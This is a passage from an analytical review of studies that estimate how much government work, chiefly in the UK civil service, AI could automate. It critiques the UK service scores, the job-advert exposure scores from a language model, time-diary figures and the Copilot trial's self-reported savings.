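The rescaled score equals the share of tasks that are routine. The invented disability benefit claim from earlier had five routine tasks and three non-routine ones, so the first step gives 2/8, or 0.25, and rescaling gives 5/8, or 0.625.

Straub and colleagues count a service as highly automatable if it scores at least 0.75, so the disability claim does not qualify. They take the cut-off from earlier research, but it has little support. Mihaylov and Tijdens used 0.70 and cited a study of American jobs by Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne. In that study, 70 per cent was the estimated probability that a whole occupation could be computerised. Mihaylov and Tijdens turned it into a share of tasks, which is a different quantity. Neither they nor Straub and colleagues give evidence that anything changes when a service passes 70 or 75 per cent.

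### The results

Most decision-based services scored well above one half.

| Routine share | Services | Proportion of the 201 |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | 1 | 0.5% |
| 0.5 to just under 0.75 | 51 | 25% |
| 0.75 to just under 1 | 83 | 41% |
| Exactly 1 | 66 | 33% |

Every service run by the two driving agencies, which issue licences and organise driving tests, passed the cut-off. Education and training services also scored high. Benefits, childcare and national security had the lowest scores by topic, and one of the least automatable services was "Appeal against a visa or immigration decision". Services with fewer tasks tended to score higher, partly because of how the score is calculated. A service with three tasks can pass the 0.75 cut-off only if all three are routine, and a service with one task must score 0 or 1. No service scored 0, so any service with a single task scored 1.

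The 149 services at or above 0.75 handle about 120 million transactions a year, which is 84 per cent of the 143 million. They make up a smaller share of the services, 74 per cent, and the two shares are easy to confuse. Computer Weekly's *Turing Institute*, a news report on the study, correctly gives 84 per cent as the share of transactions. The same 120 million are about 12 per cent of all 965 million transactions.

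LabourList's *From passports to policymaking* (2025) reports the finding more loosely, as 120 million "micro-transactions" with very high potential for automation, and gives as examples small steps within an application, such as validating a photograph. In the original study, those steps are tasks, and a transaction is the whole exchange that contains them. The difference matters when using the number to estimate savings, because one application involves several steps.

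The 84 per cent does not measure how much of the work is routine either. Once a service passes the cut-off, all its transactions count as highly automatable, including any non-routine tasks in them, while none of the transactions count in a service that scores 0.74. The method also assumes that every case within a service involves the same tasks, but in the Dutch child benefit system officials still decide a minority of cases. A British service with a high score may also have some cases that need a person, and its score would be the same whether these were 2 per cent of the total or 40 per cent.

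The study's most quoted estimate of savings is 1,200 person-years of work a year. It comes from a short calculation.

1. Assume that automation saves an average of one minute on each of the 120 million transactions in high-scoring services.
2. That makes 120 million minutes, or 2 million hours.
3. A full-time employee in the UK works about 36.4 hours a week for 46.5 weeks, or roughly 1,690 hours a year.
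4. Two million hours divided by 1,690 gives just under 1,200.

The abstract's estimate of 1,200 person-years is for all 143 million decision-based transactions, but saving a minute on each would come to about 1,400. The one-minute saving is an assumption chosen to show the scale of the opportunity, and nobody timed a transaction. A ten-minute saving would give 12,000 person-years. The estimate also leaves out the staff time needed to build the software, check its output and deal with complaints. Even at face value, 1,200 person-years is about a quarter of 1 per cent of the work of some 500,000 civil servants.

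Straub and colleagues also list how many administrative officers and assistants work in the organisations that run high-scoring services, about 70,000 for services with a score of exactly 1. This figure counts everyone of those grades in the operational delivery profession at 30 organisations, whether or not they work on the services in question, so it is not an estimate of the jobs at stake. Straub and colleagues call it a very approximate picture and say they do not believe AI can directly replace these people's labour.

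### A second rubric for generative AI

A service's routine share doesn't count non-routine work that newer AI might do. Straub and colleagues therefore devised a second measure, the Potential for Generative AI rubric, and applied it to 20 busy services with routine shares below 0.75. They graded each service's potential to benefit as none, low, medium or high. The grade reflected the service's tasks, how staff organise the work and what tools they use, since organisation and tools can differ between offices doing the same task.

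Fourteen of the 20 services received a medium grade, including applications for benefits and visas. Only one received a high grade, the service landlords use to register for an exemption from minimum energy efficiency standards. The study concluded that generative AI makes the potential for automation even higher than the routine shares indicate.

The grading rubric deliberately does not distinguish between software that replaces an official and software that helps one work faster, so a medium grade for visa applications might mean only that software could summarise the file. The rubric is closer to the exposure scores that other researchers give to occupations, but it does not explicitly test whether AI could halve the time a task takes. Services graded medium therefore cannot be added to the 149 above the cut-off. The grades are also the researchers' own judgements, based on what AI could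 do in early 2024. Language models have improved greatly since then, and a team repeating the exercise today would probably give higher grades.

### How the counting affects the score

The disability claim shows how much a score depends on choices that a researcher must make before calculating it. The claim and the officials' work are the same in every row of this table.

| How the researcher counts | Routine tasks | All tasks | Score |
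|---|---|---|---|
| As in the original example | 5 | 8 | 0.625 |
| Class "decide the case" as routine | 6 | 8 | 0.75 |
| Divide "scan and file papers" into five tasks | 9 | 12 | 0.75 |
| Leave out weighing evidence and deciding the case | 5 | 6 | 0.83 |

Each of the three changes moves the claim to or past the cut-off, and the UK study's design makes all three possible.

The last row shows the risk of working from web pages. Straub and colleagues did their research without help from the agencies that provide the services, and say they cannot be sure that their mapping is right. A claimant sees a form, a request for documents and perhaps an interview, but not the hour and a half that an official spends comparing two doctors' reports. A careful reviewer would guess that someone has to weigh the evidence, but would be less likely to guess how many separate judgements this involves. Such errors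 probably push scores up, because handling forms is the most visible part of the work and is mostly routine.

Mihaylov and Tijdens's own results for public officials suggest such an error may have occurred. They calculated each job's routine share from descriptions of what people in that job do, using the same classification and categories.

| Occupation | Routine share |
|---|---|
| Government tax and excise officials | 0.50 |
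| Government social benefits officials | 0.60 |
| Government licensing officials | 0.67 |
| General office clerks | 0.88 |
| Data entry clerks | 1.00 |

All three groups of officials are below 0.75, but three-quarters of the services are at or above it. Part of the gap may be real, because clerks also work on these services and their jobs are more routine. But if officials' work is between half and two-thirds routine, it is surprising that a third of decision-based services contain no non-routine task. Some of those services may consist of decisions that follow directly from a rule, and in others the reviewer may have missed tasks that require judgement.

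Dividing filing into several tasks makes a service look more routine, just as overlooking judgement does. Three of the four most common task statements in the UK study describe recording or storing information, and they overlap. A reviewer might apply all three to a single act, such as saving a completed form to a database. The framework does not prevent this, because it has no rule for how finely to divide work. The international classification also describes occupations throughout the world, and Straub and colleagues acknowledge that nobody adapted it to the UK public sector.

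Mihaylov and Tijdens, the source of the categories, list approving or rejecting loan applications among routine cognitive tasks, which gives a precedent for classing the decision itself as routine. Their scores for social benefits officials include no non-routine analytic work, only routine cognitive and interactive tasks. A lender may well approve loans by formula, but a benefits official may have discretion, which the score does not reflect. The 66 services with a perfect score are therefore a poor guide to where a government may remove officials, even if the reviewers listed every task correctly.

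### Tasks of unequal length

The index counts every task equally, so looking up a reference number has the same weight as deciding whether someone is too ill to work. Straub and colleagues had no data on how long tasks take and say that equal weighting could make their estimates too high or too low.

The three non-routine tasks in the disability claim were very long, but the routine share of the time would be well below the score of 0.625 even if the difference in length were smaller. If each routine task took 4 minutes and each non-routine task took 20, the five routine tasks would take 20 minutes and the other three would take 60, so routine work would be 25 per cent of the time.

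More generally, if a share s of a service's tasks is routine, and a non-routine task takes k times as long as a routine one, the routine share of the time is

s / (s + k(1 − s)).

With k = 5, as in the example, routine work takes up only 37.5 per cent of the time in a service at the cut-off of 0.75. For it to take up three-quarters of the time, about 94 per cent of the tasks would have to be routine, so a service with seven tasks, close to the average in the study, would need all seven to be routine. The index can also understate the potential for automation if routine tasks take longer than non-routine ones, perhaps because staff must scan hundreds of pages. With k = ½, routine work would take up 77 per cent of the time on the disability claim.

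This objection weakens the 84 per cent figure less than it might seem to. The 66 services whose tasks are all routine would score the same under any weights. Straub and colleagues report that the 70 services scoring 0.9 or higher handle roughly 90 million transactions, so unless the other four are very large, the 66 fully routine services handle most of the 120 million transactions. The objection applies fully to the 83 services scoring between 0.75 and 1, and to any reading of a score as the proportion of staff time that software could save.

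Researchers can collect the missing data. The Office for National Statistics ran a pilot in which public sector workers recorded their activities in an online diary, and Nguyen (2025), in *Working time in the public sector*, used the results to look for work that AI might take over. The Turing Institute itself used time diaries in a 2025 study of public sector jobs. Diaries record what people do all day, but an agency would still need to divide that time among services, which it could do by timing a sample of real cases.

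### Work that computers already do

Straub and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how many of the tasks they classed as routine were already automated. This is the study's most important gap for estimating savings, because the task framework predicts that computers will have taken over the most routine work first. If that holds for British government, the services with the highest scores have the least left to automate.

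One of the most common task statements concerns filing completed documents on a computer's hard drive or a disk. When an applicant submits an online form, the system stores the data immediately, and no official files anything. A reviewer who included that task would increase the service's routine share, although automating the task would save no one any time.

Suppose that computers already handle 60 per cent of the 120 million transactions without staff. This figure is invented, but it is lower than the share of Dutch child benefit cases that a computer decides. Saving a minute on each of the remaining 48 million transactions would then free about 470 person-years, instead of the headline 1,200. Existing automation affects the estimate most for fully routine services, where the objection about unequal weights is weakest.

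A high score may therefore mean either that officials still type and check by hand, and ordinary software would save a great deal of work, or that the agency automated these tasks years ago. The 2024 study separates the two cases only for services that give information, which it treated as already automated.

### Two meanings of "routine"

The word "routine" has caused trouble throughout this branch of economics. Sebastian and Biagi (2018), in *The Routine Biased Technical Change hypothesis*, a review for the European Commission, trace much of it to confusing work that feels repetitive to the person doing it with work that a programmer could put into code. Driving a lorry may be monotonous, but when they wrote, it required skills that machines had not matched. Workers who answer surveys can say how repetitive their jobs are, but usually not whether a computer could do them.

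A job can be routine in one sense and not the other. An American survey asked dental hygienists how important repeating the same activities over and over is to their job, and 99 per cent said very or extremely important. Economists have used answers to this question to measure routine cognitive work. Mihaylov and Tijdens object that nobody could program a computer to do what a hygienist does.

Sebastian and Biagi found that researchers also measure the same category in different ways. Some studies have measured non-routine manual work by the coordination of eye, hand and foot, another by the time spent on physical tasks, and another by activities such as repairing houses and restoring art. One study used the absence of face-to-face contact with customers as a sign of routine work. By that test, an immigration appeal that a judge decides on paper would look more routine than the same appeal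 at a hearing, although the legal question would be the same.

Different measures of task content agree least on routine cognitive work, which includes most of the paperwork in public administration. Mihaylov and Tijdens compared their measures with those that Daron Acemoglu and David Autor had built from American surveys. The correlation across occupations, where 1 would mean perfect agreement, was 0.70 for non-routine analytic work but only 0.41 for routine cognitive work. A comparison with a German team's measures gave 0.71 and 0.57, respectively. Researchers who used a different classification could therefore reach noticeably different results for the same 201 services.

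Straub and colleagues treat a task as routine if it can be put into code, but they also describe decision-based transactions as complex and repetitive, which could suggest that routine means repetitive. A visa officer may decide forty applications a day by the same procedure, yet each decision may depend on whether the applicant's account of a planned visit is believable, and nobody can write a rule for that. A large number of similar cases makes automation more worthwhile where it is possible, but does not make a task easier to put into code.

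Some of the work that Sebastian and Biagi review treats routine as part of how an organisation arranges a task, like teamwork or the freedom to set one's own pace. On this view, the routine share of an office's work depends on how the office is currently run, and a new manager could change it.

### A partly circular argument

Mihaylov and Tijdens classed a task as routine if they judged that any kind of computer technology could replace the person doing it. Straub and colleagues then assumed, as earlier researchers had, that routine tasks are the easiest to automate, and concluded that services with many routine tasks are highly automatable. This conclusion largely restates the classification, because Mihaylov and Tijdens had already judged that computers could do the routine tasks.

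The argument is only partly circular, because the study adds information about which tasks each service involves and how many transactions it handles. The classification alone did not determine that immigration appeals would score lower than driving licences, or that 70 of the 201 services would account for most of the volume. These findings can help a government decide where to look first, but they cannot confirm that the work in those services is automatable, because the researchers made that judgement at the start.

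The classification also depends on when it was made, because Mihaylov and Tijdens assessed each task by what was feasible at the time. They warned that the answers could change. In 2019 they classed translating documents as routine and driving as non-routine. They expected self-driving cars to make driving routine soon, and robot taxis have since done so in some cities. If the same tasks were classified again today, many more would count as routine, and the average score of British services would rise even if nothing in government had changed. This makes the index awkward for comparing one year with another.

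Mihaylov and Tijdens were more cautious about prediction than many who have used their measures. They found 27 occupations made up entirely of routine tasks, including bank tellers, payroll clerks and typists, and about 400,000 people in the Netherlands still worked in them in 2017. They wrote that a high routine share is "by no means a guarantee for automation". If a machine could do all of a payroll clerk's tasks and employers kept hiring payroll clerks, either the classification was wrong or something else was holding employers back, such as cost, old computer systems or the need for someone to answer questions. An index built only from tasks cannot show which explanation is right.

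Autor and colleagues avoided circular reasoning because their measure of routine work long predated the computer use they compared it with. To test the British scores in a similar way, researchers would record how many decisions officials now make by hand in each service, then check some years later whether the services with high scores had reduced that work more than the others. They would need figures on staff time that the 2024 study did not have. Straub and colleagues call for more detailed research inside government, with the officials who deliver the services. No later version of their paper or independent replication seems to have appeared since March 2024.

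## Scoring public jobs: occupations, job adverts and time diaries

Straub and colleagues estimated that 84 per cent of the UK's decision-based transactions are in highly automatable services, but they did not know who does the work or how long it takes. Other researchers have started with the workforce and scored occupations, job adverts or work diary entries. Their results for public employees range from under 7 per cent to 41 per cent, and a government estimate for the most junior staff reaches 62 per cent. Because each study counts something different, the researchers disagree less about what machines can do than these figures suggest.

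### Occupations in Brazil and Italy

Early forecasts for whole economies scored occupations. Frey and Osborne put 47 per cent of American jobs at high risk of automation. A later OECD study allowed for the different tasks that people in the same occupation do, and found only 9 per cent at high risk. Adamczyk, Monasterio and Fochezatto (2021), in *Automation in the future of public sector employment*, cite both results, along with forecasts for Brazil's formal workforce that range from 29 to 56.5 per cent. They object that such forecasts rely on subjective classifications, and base their own on employment records instead. They assume that Brazil's federal government lags behind private firms in São Paulo, the richest state, and will eventually follow them.

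1. They measured how employment in each group of occupations changed in São Paulo's private sector from 2010 to 2018. They subtracted the part that reflected growth or decline in the whole economy and in each industry, and attributed the rest to automation.
2. They took the official task descriptions of 2,601 occupations and gave most weight to words that are common in one description and rare in the others.
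3. They trained a statistical model to predict the employment change from the weighted words, and used it to give every occupation a score from 0 to 1.
4. They applied the scores to 521,701 full-time civilian employees of the federal government, who worked in 389 occupations in December 2017.

The study found that 104,670 people, or 20.1 per cent, worked in occupations highly susceptible to automation. They earned only 11.5 per cent of the payroll because they were less educated and worse paid than their colleagues.

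The 20 per cent figure depends heavily on the definition of "highly susceptible". Adamczyk and colleagues gave the label to the top quarter of the government's occupations, those scoring above 0.87, and they stress that the score is a ranking and not a probability. A ranking always has a top quarter, so about 97 occupations would have received the label even if machines could do none of the work. The figure is also sensitive to the exact cut-off, because some 90,700 of the 104,670 people have scores between 0.87 and 0.88, including 73,208 administrative assistants. A cut-off of 0.88 would have reduced the total to about 13,000 people, or 2.5 per cent of staff.

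The measure has an advantage over the British service scores because nobody had to judge in advance which tasks a computer could do. But it records which occupations shrank, and an occupation can shrink within its industry for reasons other than automation, such as outsourcing. Steel fixers, bricklayers and carpenters come near the top of the ranking, although bricklaying is a clear case of non-routine manual work. Typists fit the theory better. The government employed 4,559 of them in 2017 and abolished the occupation by decree the next month.

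In *Automation in public sector jobs and services* (2023), Bonomi Savignon, Zecchinelli and colleagues estimated the money value of automation in Italy by multiplying each occupation's wage bill by its probability of automation. They took the probabilities from a 2019 study of British jobs by the UK's Office for National Statistics, matched them to 109 occupations in the Italian finance ministry's accounts, and spread the effect evenly over ten years. In their example, a health and safety officer earns €45,000 and has a 35.8 per cent probability of automation, so the job contributes 3.58 per cent of its salary, about €1,600, each year. The average probability was 32.3 per cent and the total value €3.45 billion a year. They called occupations at 70 per cent or more highly automatable and those below 30 per cent hardly automatable, but these cut-offs don't affect the total, which includes every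 occupation.

Bonomi Savignon and colleagues read the 35.8 per cent as the share of the officer's tasks that technology will displace, though they acknowledge that the British figures are probabilities for a whole occupation and not strictly shares of tasks. Both readings give the same expected saving. The difference matters to a personnel manager, because on the first reading every officer loses about a third of the work, while on the second there is about a one in three chance that the occupation disappears. The €3.45 billion is also the saving from only one year's step, a tenth of the full effect. If machines take on another tenth each year and keep the work they already do, the annual saving in the tenth year would be ten times larger. The calculation leaves out the cost of the technology.

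The Italian team also scored 53 types of public service, from copying court documents to nursing. Three experts, one from the British government, one from a technology company and one from an IT consultancy, consulted colleagues and then estimated the probability that each service could be automated within ten years. Their estimates gave a total of €3.05 billion a year. The two totals are close, but this is only weak support for either, since both apply similar criteria to the same government's pay.

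### Routine time by grade

The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology estimated the share of time civil servants in each grade spend on routine tasks that AI could automate. POLITICO obtained the figures through freedom of information requests, and Government Transformation's *Government estimates AI could do 62% of administrative assistant's work* lists them. The order of the middle grades looks wrong.

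| Grade, most junior first | Routine time as reported | With the two middle figures exchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Administrative assistant | 62% | 62% |
| Executive officer | 48% | 48% |
| Higher executive officer | 23% | 43% |
| Senior executive officer | 43% | 23% |
| Senior civil service | 0% | 0% |

As reported, senior executive officers do nearly twice as much routine work as higher executive officers, who are one grade below them. If the two figures are swapped, the share of routine work falls steadily with seniority, which is probably what the department estimated. *All civil servants to get AI training* (Horton, 2025) gives the figures in the same order as reported, but it also drew on POLITICO's documents, so it does not independently confirm them. The labels may have been swapped because official lists often put the senior grade of the pair first. For example, the Institute for Government's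 *Civil service grades* runs from junior to senior but calls this group "SEO/HEO".

The score of zero for senior civil servants is hard to take literally, since they also answer email and approve expenses. It may reflect their formal duties better than their daily work. Even if it is accurate, AI could still help them with non-routine work such as drafting a policy paper.

### What the government has published about the £36 billion

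In January 2025 the UK government's *State of digital government review* estimated that full use of digital technology could bring the public sector more than £45 billion a year in savings and productivity gains. In April a minister broke this down into £36 billion from automating routine tasks, £4 billion from moving services online and £6 billion from reducing fraud, in an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Electronic Government* (2025). *Automating 'routine tasks' could save £36bn a year, DSIT minister says* (Dunton, 2025) gives the last two as a combined £10 billion.

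The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Correspondence from Parliamentary Under-Secretary of State for AI and Digital Government* (2025) is a letter of 10 April about the methodology. In it, the minister said in one sentence that officials had analysed the civil service, scaled the result up to the wider public sector and added case studies. She promised a fuller account "in due course". In May, a peer asked for a breakdown by department and for the investment required. The ministry's reply, in Parallel Parliament's *Electronic Government* (2025), referred back to the January review.

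The method is therefore public only in outline. Government Transformation reported that the department intended to release an accessible version of the method behind the grade estimates, along with the model's code, but had set no date. The department doesn't seem to have released either for the 62 per cent or £36 billion figures. The Government Digital Service offers departments a general method on GitHub, according to Global Government Forum's *UK outlines methods to quantify benefits of digital investment in government*, but that method doesn't include the inputs behind particular figures.

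The scaling matters more than any other step. The civil service employs about half a million people and the public sector around six million, so most of the £36 billion depends on applying a result for a largely office-based workforce to hospitals, schools and police forces. Laura Gilbert, the government's former head of AI, told MPs that the method was "perfectly good" but also "a guess", according to Computer Weekly's *Will the government be able to achieve its £45bn savings target*. An MP later asked why the £45 billion was missing from the government's 2025 spending plans. The Treasury replied that the figure was a long-term estimate of potential benefits, according to Parallel Parliament's *Public Sector* (2025).

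### From job adverts to tasks

*Beyond Automation* (Ledingham, Hollins and colleagues, December 2025) gives a fully documented estimate for the civil service. Seven of its eight authors worked at the Government Digital Service, which belongs to the same department. The paper scored job adverts because occupational lists give everyone with the same title the same tasks. It uses economists to illustrate the problem. The international classification gives an economist 12 tasks, which a language model scored at 0.74 on average for exposure to AI. The American list gives 13 core tasks, which averaged 0.65. Under a common cut-off of 0.70, the job would count as automatable on the first list but not on the second. The civil service advertised 2,773 jobs for economists, and their scores varied widely.

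Ledingham and colleagues collected 193,497 vacancies posted between January 2019 and December 2024 by 37 organisations that employ 85 per cent of the civil service. They asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic language model, to list the tasks in each job description and score each task from 0 to 1 for "potential automation of the task with GPT technology". This produced 1,542,411 tasks, about eight per job, with an average score of 0.53. They classed the 30 per cent of tasks that scored 0.7 or more as highly exposed.

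An advert does not state how long each task takes, so the team inferred time from order. Employers tend to list the main duties first. Each task therefore receives three-quarters of the weight of the one before it. For a job with T tasks, the share of working time given to the task in position t is

D(t) = 0.75^(t − 1) / (1 + 0.75 + 0.75² + … + 0.75^(T − 1)).

Their example is a visa job with a salary cost of £38,680.

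| Task, in the advert's order | Exposure score | Share of time |
|---|---|---|
| Process visit visa applications from several countries | 0.8 | 0.30 |
| Run remote printing for migration casework | 0.9 | 0.23 |
| Handle complex visa applications that need detailed assessment | 0.6 | 0.17 |
| Introduce services that improve the customer's experience | 0.4 | 0.13 |
| Manage change in the decision-making centre | 0.3 | 0.10 |
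| Lead on staff matters | 0.2 | 0.07 |

The first two tasks are highly exposed and take 53 per cent of the time, or £20,500 of the salary. If every task took equally long, the two would take a third of the time, or about £12,900. For the civil service as a whole, weighting tasks equally changed the totals only a little, because in other jobs the exposed tasks come last.

The visa job's scores also do not account for existing software or the law. Printing has the highest score, though it needs no generative AI and software may already do most of it. The first task scores 0.8, even though processing an application can include deciding it, and the prompt did not cover whether the law gives an official a choice or requires a person to decide.

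### Two measures of a highly exposed job

Ledingham and colleagues report that about 18 per cent of jobs are highly exposed and 20 per cent have low exposure. They did not set cut-offs in advance, but used a clustering algorithm to group similar adverts by the average score of their tasks and by how much the scores varied within the job.

| Group | Share of adverts | Average score | Variation within the job |
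|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20.8% | 0.38 | Low |
| Augmentation | 30.6% | 0.48 | High |
| Adaptation | 31.0% | 0.59 | High |
| Automation | 17.7% | 0.70 | Low |

Nearly half of senior civil service jobs are in the low group, compared with 21 per cent of administrative jobs and 9 per cent of executive officer jobs. Records management and administrative support take up about 60 per cent of the time in the most junior jobs of the automation group. The pattern by grade broadly resembles the department's estimate of routine time, except that executive officers are less likely than administrative staff to be in the low group. Still, 36 per cent of senior jobs are in the augmentation group, where a few tasks score highly and most do not.

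The financial estimate uses a stricter test. A job counts as fully automatable if highly exposed tasks take at least 80 per cent of its time, and Ledingham and colleagues count its whole salary as a cost reduction. For jobs below that threshold, they count only the salary for the exposed hours, as a productivity gain. Junior jobs were scarce among the adverts, so they also weighted the adverts to match the real workforce. The Department for Work and Pensions, which runs the main benefits, employs 16 per cent of civil servants but accounts for only 3 per cent of the adverts.

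| Result for the whole civil service | Full-time jobs | Share | Annual value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully automatable | 34,182 | 6.7% | £1.1 billion in cost reductions |
| Partly automatable | 392,065 | 76% | £5.2 billion in productivity gains |
| No highly exposed task | 89,901 | 18% | None |

The £1.1 billion comes from the 6.7 per cent of jobs that are fully automatable, not from the 18 per cent in the automation group. The two are easy to confuse because the automation group contains 34,199 adverts, almost the same number as the 34,182 fully automatable jobs.

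Ledingham and colleagues conclude that most of the value will come from higher productivity rather than from removing jobs. That conclusion depends largely on their cut-off, which is 80 per cent of a job's time spent on exposed tasks. A job at 79 per cent adds 79 per cent of its salary to the productivity total, while a job at 80 per cent adds its whole salary to the cost reductions. Raising or lowering the cut-off mainly moves money between the two totals. They tested every level and found that productivity gains were larger at cut-offs of 60 per cent and above, while at 30 per cent and below the cost reductions exceeded £10 billion. They consider it unrealistic to abolish a job because 30 per cent of it is exposed, which is reasonable, but 80 per cent is also a judgement, because no one observed what departments do when a job reaches that point.

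The combined total is less sensitive to the cut-off. Highly exposed tasks account for roughly 30 per cent of a pay bill of about £20 billion, however the savings are labelled. Counting tasks with medium scores, from 0.5 to 0.7, would raise the productivity gains to £10 billion and the exposed share to more than half. The £6.3 billion in the main estimate is also the natural figure to compare with the ministers' £36 billion. If the two figures rested on similar assumptions, nearly £30 billion of the £36 billion would have to come from public employees outside the civil service.

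The £5.2 billion is the salary cost of 5.2 million hours a week, and the Treasury receives none of it unless departments use the hours well or employ fewer people. The chair of the Public Accounts Committee wrote to the Cabinet Office's top official to ask how projected time savings would become benefits, and whether these would outweigh the cost of licences, training, maintenance and cyber security (House of Commons, *AI efficiencies*, 2026). In June 2026, MPs on the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee also questioned the evidence for claimed savings from AI, according to LMC's summary of their report in *Parliamentary reports on frailty and the role of technology*.

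### The job redesign step

Ledingham and colleagues tried to work out what staff would do with the freed time. They excluded the 7,779 adverts for fully automatable jobs and the 39,575 with no highly exposed task, which left about 146,000. For each, they deleted the exposed tasks and gave the language model the job title and the remaining tasks. The model then picked one "focus task" to receive all the freed time and gave a reason. In the median job, this moved 31 per cent of working time to the focus task.

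Strategic leadership was a theme in 26 per cent of the focus tasks the model selected, complex problem-solving in 18 per cent, and managing relationships and communication in 17 per cent. In an average 37-hour week, a worker would spend 97 fewer minutes on data analysis, 62 fewer on records and 40 fewer on administrative support. They would spend 91 more minutes dealing with outside parties and colleagues, 72 more leading teams and 22 more on policy. The lowest-paid tenth would have 48 per cent of their time freed, compared with 21 per cent for the best-paid tenth. For the lowest-paid, the model often selected more administration or record-keeping as the focus task because little else remained in the advert.

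The procedure partly causes this shift towards work that suits people better than machines, because the model could choose only from tasks it had already scored below 0.7. Ledingham and colleagues therefore also let it invent new tasks for a tenth of the jobs. The share of time spent on risk management then rose from 9 to 21 per cent, mostly because the model proposed that each worker should check and govern the AI. The researchers think this overstates the change, since a central team would probably do much of that work.

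The same objection applies to the main result, because the model processed each job separately. An extra 72 minutes of team leadership a week across 392,065 jobs equals about 12,700 full-time posts, but nobody checked whether there would be that many more people to lead. The redesign also has no effect on the £5.2 billion, because freed hours are valued at the same salary whether staff spend them on leadership or filing. The figure therefore assumes, without showing, that the new work is worth as much as the old.

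### A model's opinion of what models can do

The exposure scores are a language model's predictions from one line of description. Nobody tested the model on the tasks themselves, such as processing visa applications. Ledingham and colleagues compared its scores for 100 tasks with those of an academic who studies AI and three civil service data scientists who had built AI tools. The rank correlation between the model and each person averaged 0.67, where 1 would mean they ranked the tasks in the same order. The four people agreed poorly with one another, at 0.53 on a scale where researchers usually want at least 0.67. The team concluded that the model was a useful and potentially more consistent scorer.

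Consistency is an advantage when there are 1.5 million tasks to score, but consistent scores can still be wrong, and the model tended to score tasks higher than people did. Ranking the tasks correctly isn't enough, because the savings depend on whether each task scores at least 0.7. The model nearly always gave scores in steps of 0.1, and lowering every score by one step would move every task at exactly 0.7 into the medium category and remove its hours from the estimate.

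The team also tried three other language models, whose scores broadly agreed with the first model's. But one of them, Mistral Large, consistently gave lower average scores to jobs in the upper half of the range. Agreement between models is weaker evidence than agreement with a test, because developers train them on much of the same text and they may make the same mistakes about AI. As with the generative AI grades for services, newer models would probably give higher scores, but these would still be judgements of text.

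Ledingham and colleagues point out that employers write job adverts to attract applicants, so the adverts may leave out dull administration, and the true potential for saving time may be larger than estimated. The model also split the work into more tasks than a person did, finding an average of 12 per advert in a sample of 200, compared with the person's 8. Splitting one duty into two gives it more weight in the calculation, as happened with the filing of papers in the earlier disability claim.

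### Time diaries

Time diaries record the dull work that job adverts leave out. The Alan Turing Institute's *Mapping the Potential* (2025) used the Office for National Statistics' survey of how public sector workers spend their time, and covered staff such as teachers as well as civil servants. The researchers assessed whether generative AI could support each of 91 activities from the survey. According to Werner (2025), in *Report Finds Generative AI Could Support 41% of Public Sector Work*, they found that it could support about 41 per cent of public sector work time, with the greatest potential in administrative and routine tasks. The UK government gave email and lesson planning as examples when it publicised the result.

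Here the time weights come from records of working days, which the service scores and adverts lacked. A researcher still has to judge whether AI could do the work, and judges each activity as a whole. A caseworker's half hour of email might include a reply confirming an appointment, which a template could handle, and a reply to a recently bereaved claimant, but the diary records only thirty minutes of email.

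The word "support" covers both replacing an official at a step and helping one, as do the generative AI grades for services. Civil Service World's *Which tasks do public servants spend too long on?* includes both among its uses for record-keeping. Processing forms by set criteria could remove the official from the step, whereas summarising case files still leaves the official to check the result and decide.

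The 41 per cent, about 15 hours of a 37-hour week, is therefore the time spent on work that AI could help with, and the time saved would be smaller. Halving the time those activities take would save about 7.6 hours a week, and cutting it by a tenth would save about 1.5 hours. Only measurements of people at work can show which estimate is closer.

### Why the estimates differ

The estimates measure different things, so a larger figure does not mean that its researchers are more optimistic about AI. For example, one set of scores for civil service adverts produces several headline figures. About 30 per cent of the pay bill goes on highly exposed tasks, but only 6.7 per cent of jobs consist almost entirely of such tasks, because the exposed work is spread across most of the workforce. Counting jobs therefore usually gives a lower figure than counting hours. The figure also depends on the cut-off,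 as the Brazilian administrative assistants show, and on whether the study looks at replacing staff or helping them.

| Estimate | Unit scored | What the score measures | Cut-off | Source of time weights | Replacement or support | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK services, 2024 | Service | Routine share of tasks | 75% of tasks | None, all tasks equal | Replacement | 84% of decision-based transactions |
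| Brazil, 2021 | Occupation | Likeness to occupations that shrank in São Paulo | Top quarter of occupations | None | Replacement | 20.1% of staff |
| Italy, 2023 | Occupation | Probability of automation | None for the total | None, pay only | Replacement | 32.3% on average, €3.45 billion a year |
| UK grades, 2025 | Grade | Routine share of time | Not published | Not published | Replacement | 62% for the most junior grade, 0% for the most senior |
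| UK adverts, grouped, 2025 | Job advert | Average and spread of exposure scores | Set by the algorithm | Order of tasks in the advert | Both | 17.7% of adverts in the most exposed group |
| UK adverts, savings, 2025 | Job advert | Time on tasks scoring 0.7 or more | 80% of time | Order of tasks in the advert | Replacement above the cut-off, freed time below it | 6.7% of jobs fully and 76% partly automatable |
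| British time diaries, 2025 | Activity | Whether generative AI could support it | Coded activity by activity | Workers' diaries | Support | 41% of work time |

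## Controlled trials and tests on government work

The forecasts for services and jobs all depend on someone's judgement of a written description of the work. Governments and researchers have also tested AI on the work itself, and their results help decide between two predictions.

The 2003 framework predicts that machines will replace people in routine tasks and only assist them in non-routine ones. Exposure scores do not use that division, and they imply large effects on non-routine cognitive work too, such as drafting and legal analysis. A modest saving on drafting would fit both predictions, because the framework also predicts that computers will help with analytic work. The predictions differ on whether AI saves more time on drafting than on a routine task such as scheduling, and on whether it can do a non-routine task well without an official.

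### The UK's Copilot trial

The largest trial gave 20,000 staff in 12 UK public organisations licences for Microsoft 365 Copilot from 30 September to 31 December 2024. Copilot is an assistant that drafts text, summarises meetings and searches a user's files from within programs such as Word and Outlook. According to the Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025), users saved an average of 26 minutes a day, or about 13 working days a year.

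The figure comes from a survey towards the end of the trial, in which users chose a band for their average daily saving, from less than five minutes to more than an hour. Analysts took the midpoint of each band and counted the top one as 60 minutes. Nobody timed any work and there was no comparison group, so the figure depends on users' own guesses of how long the same work would have taken without Copilot.

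The survey respondents also used the tool more than other licence holders did. Only 2 per cent of the 7,115 respondents had never used it, but about a fifth of licence holders were inactive in any given month, according to the usage data. The UK government's press release *Landmark government trial shows AI could save civil servants nearly 2 weeks* nevertheless applies the survey average to all 20,000 licence holders to reach a total saving of 1,130 person-years. If the inactive fifth saved nothing, the average would be nearer 21 minutes.

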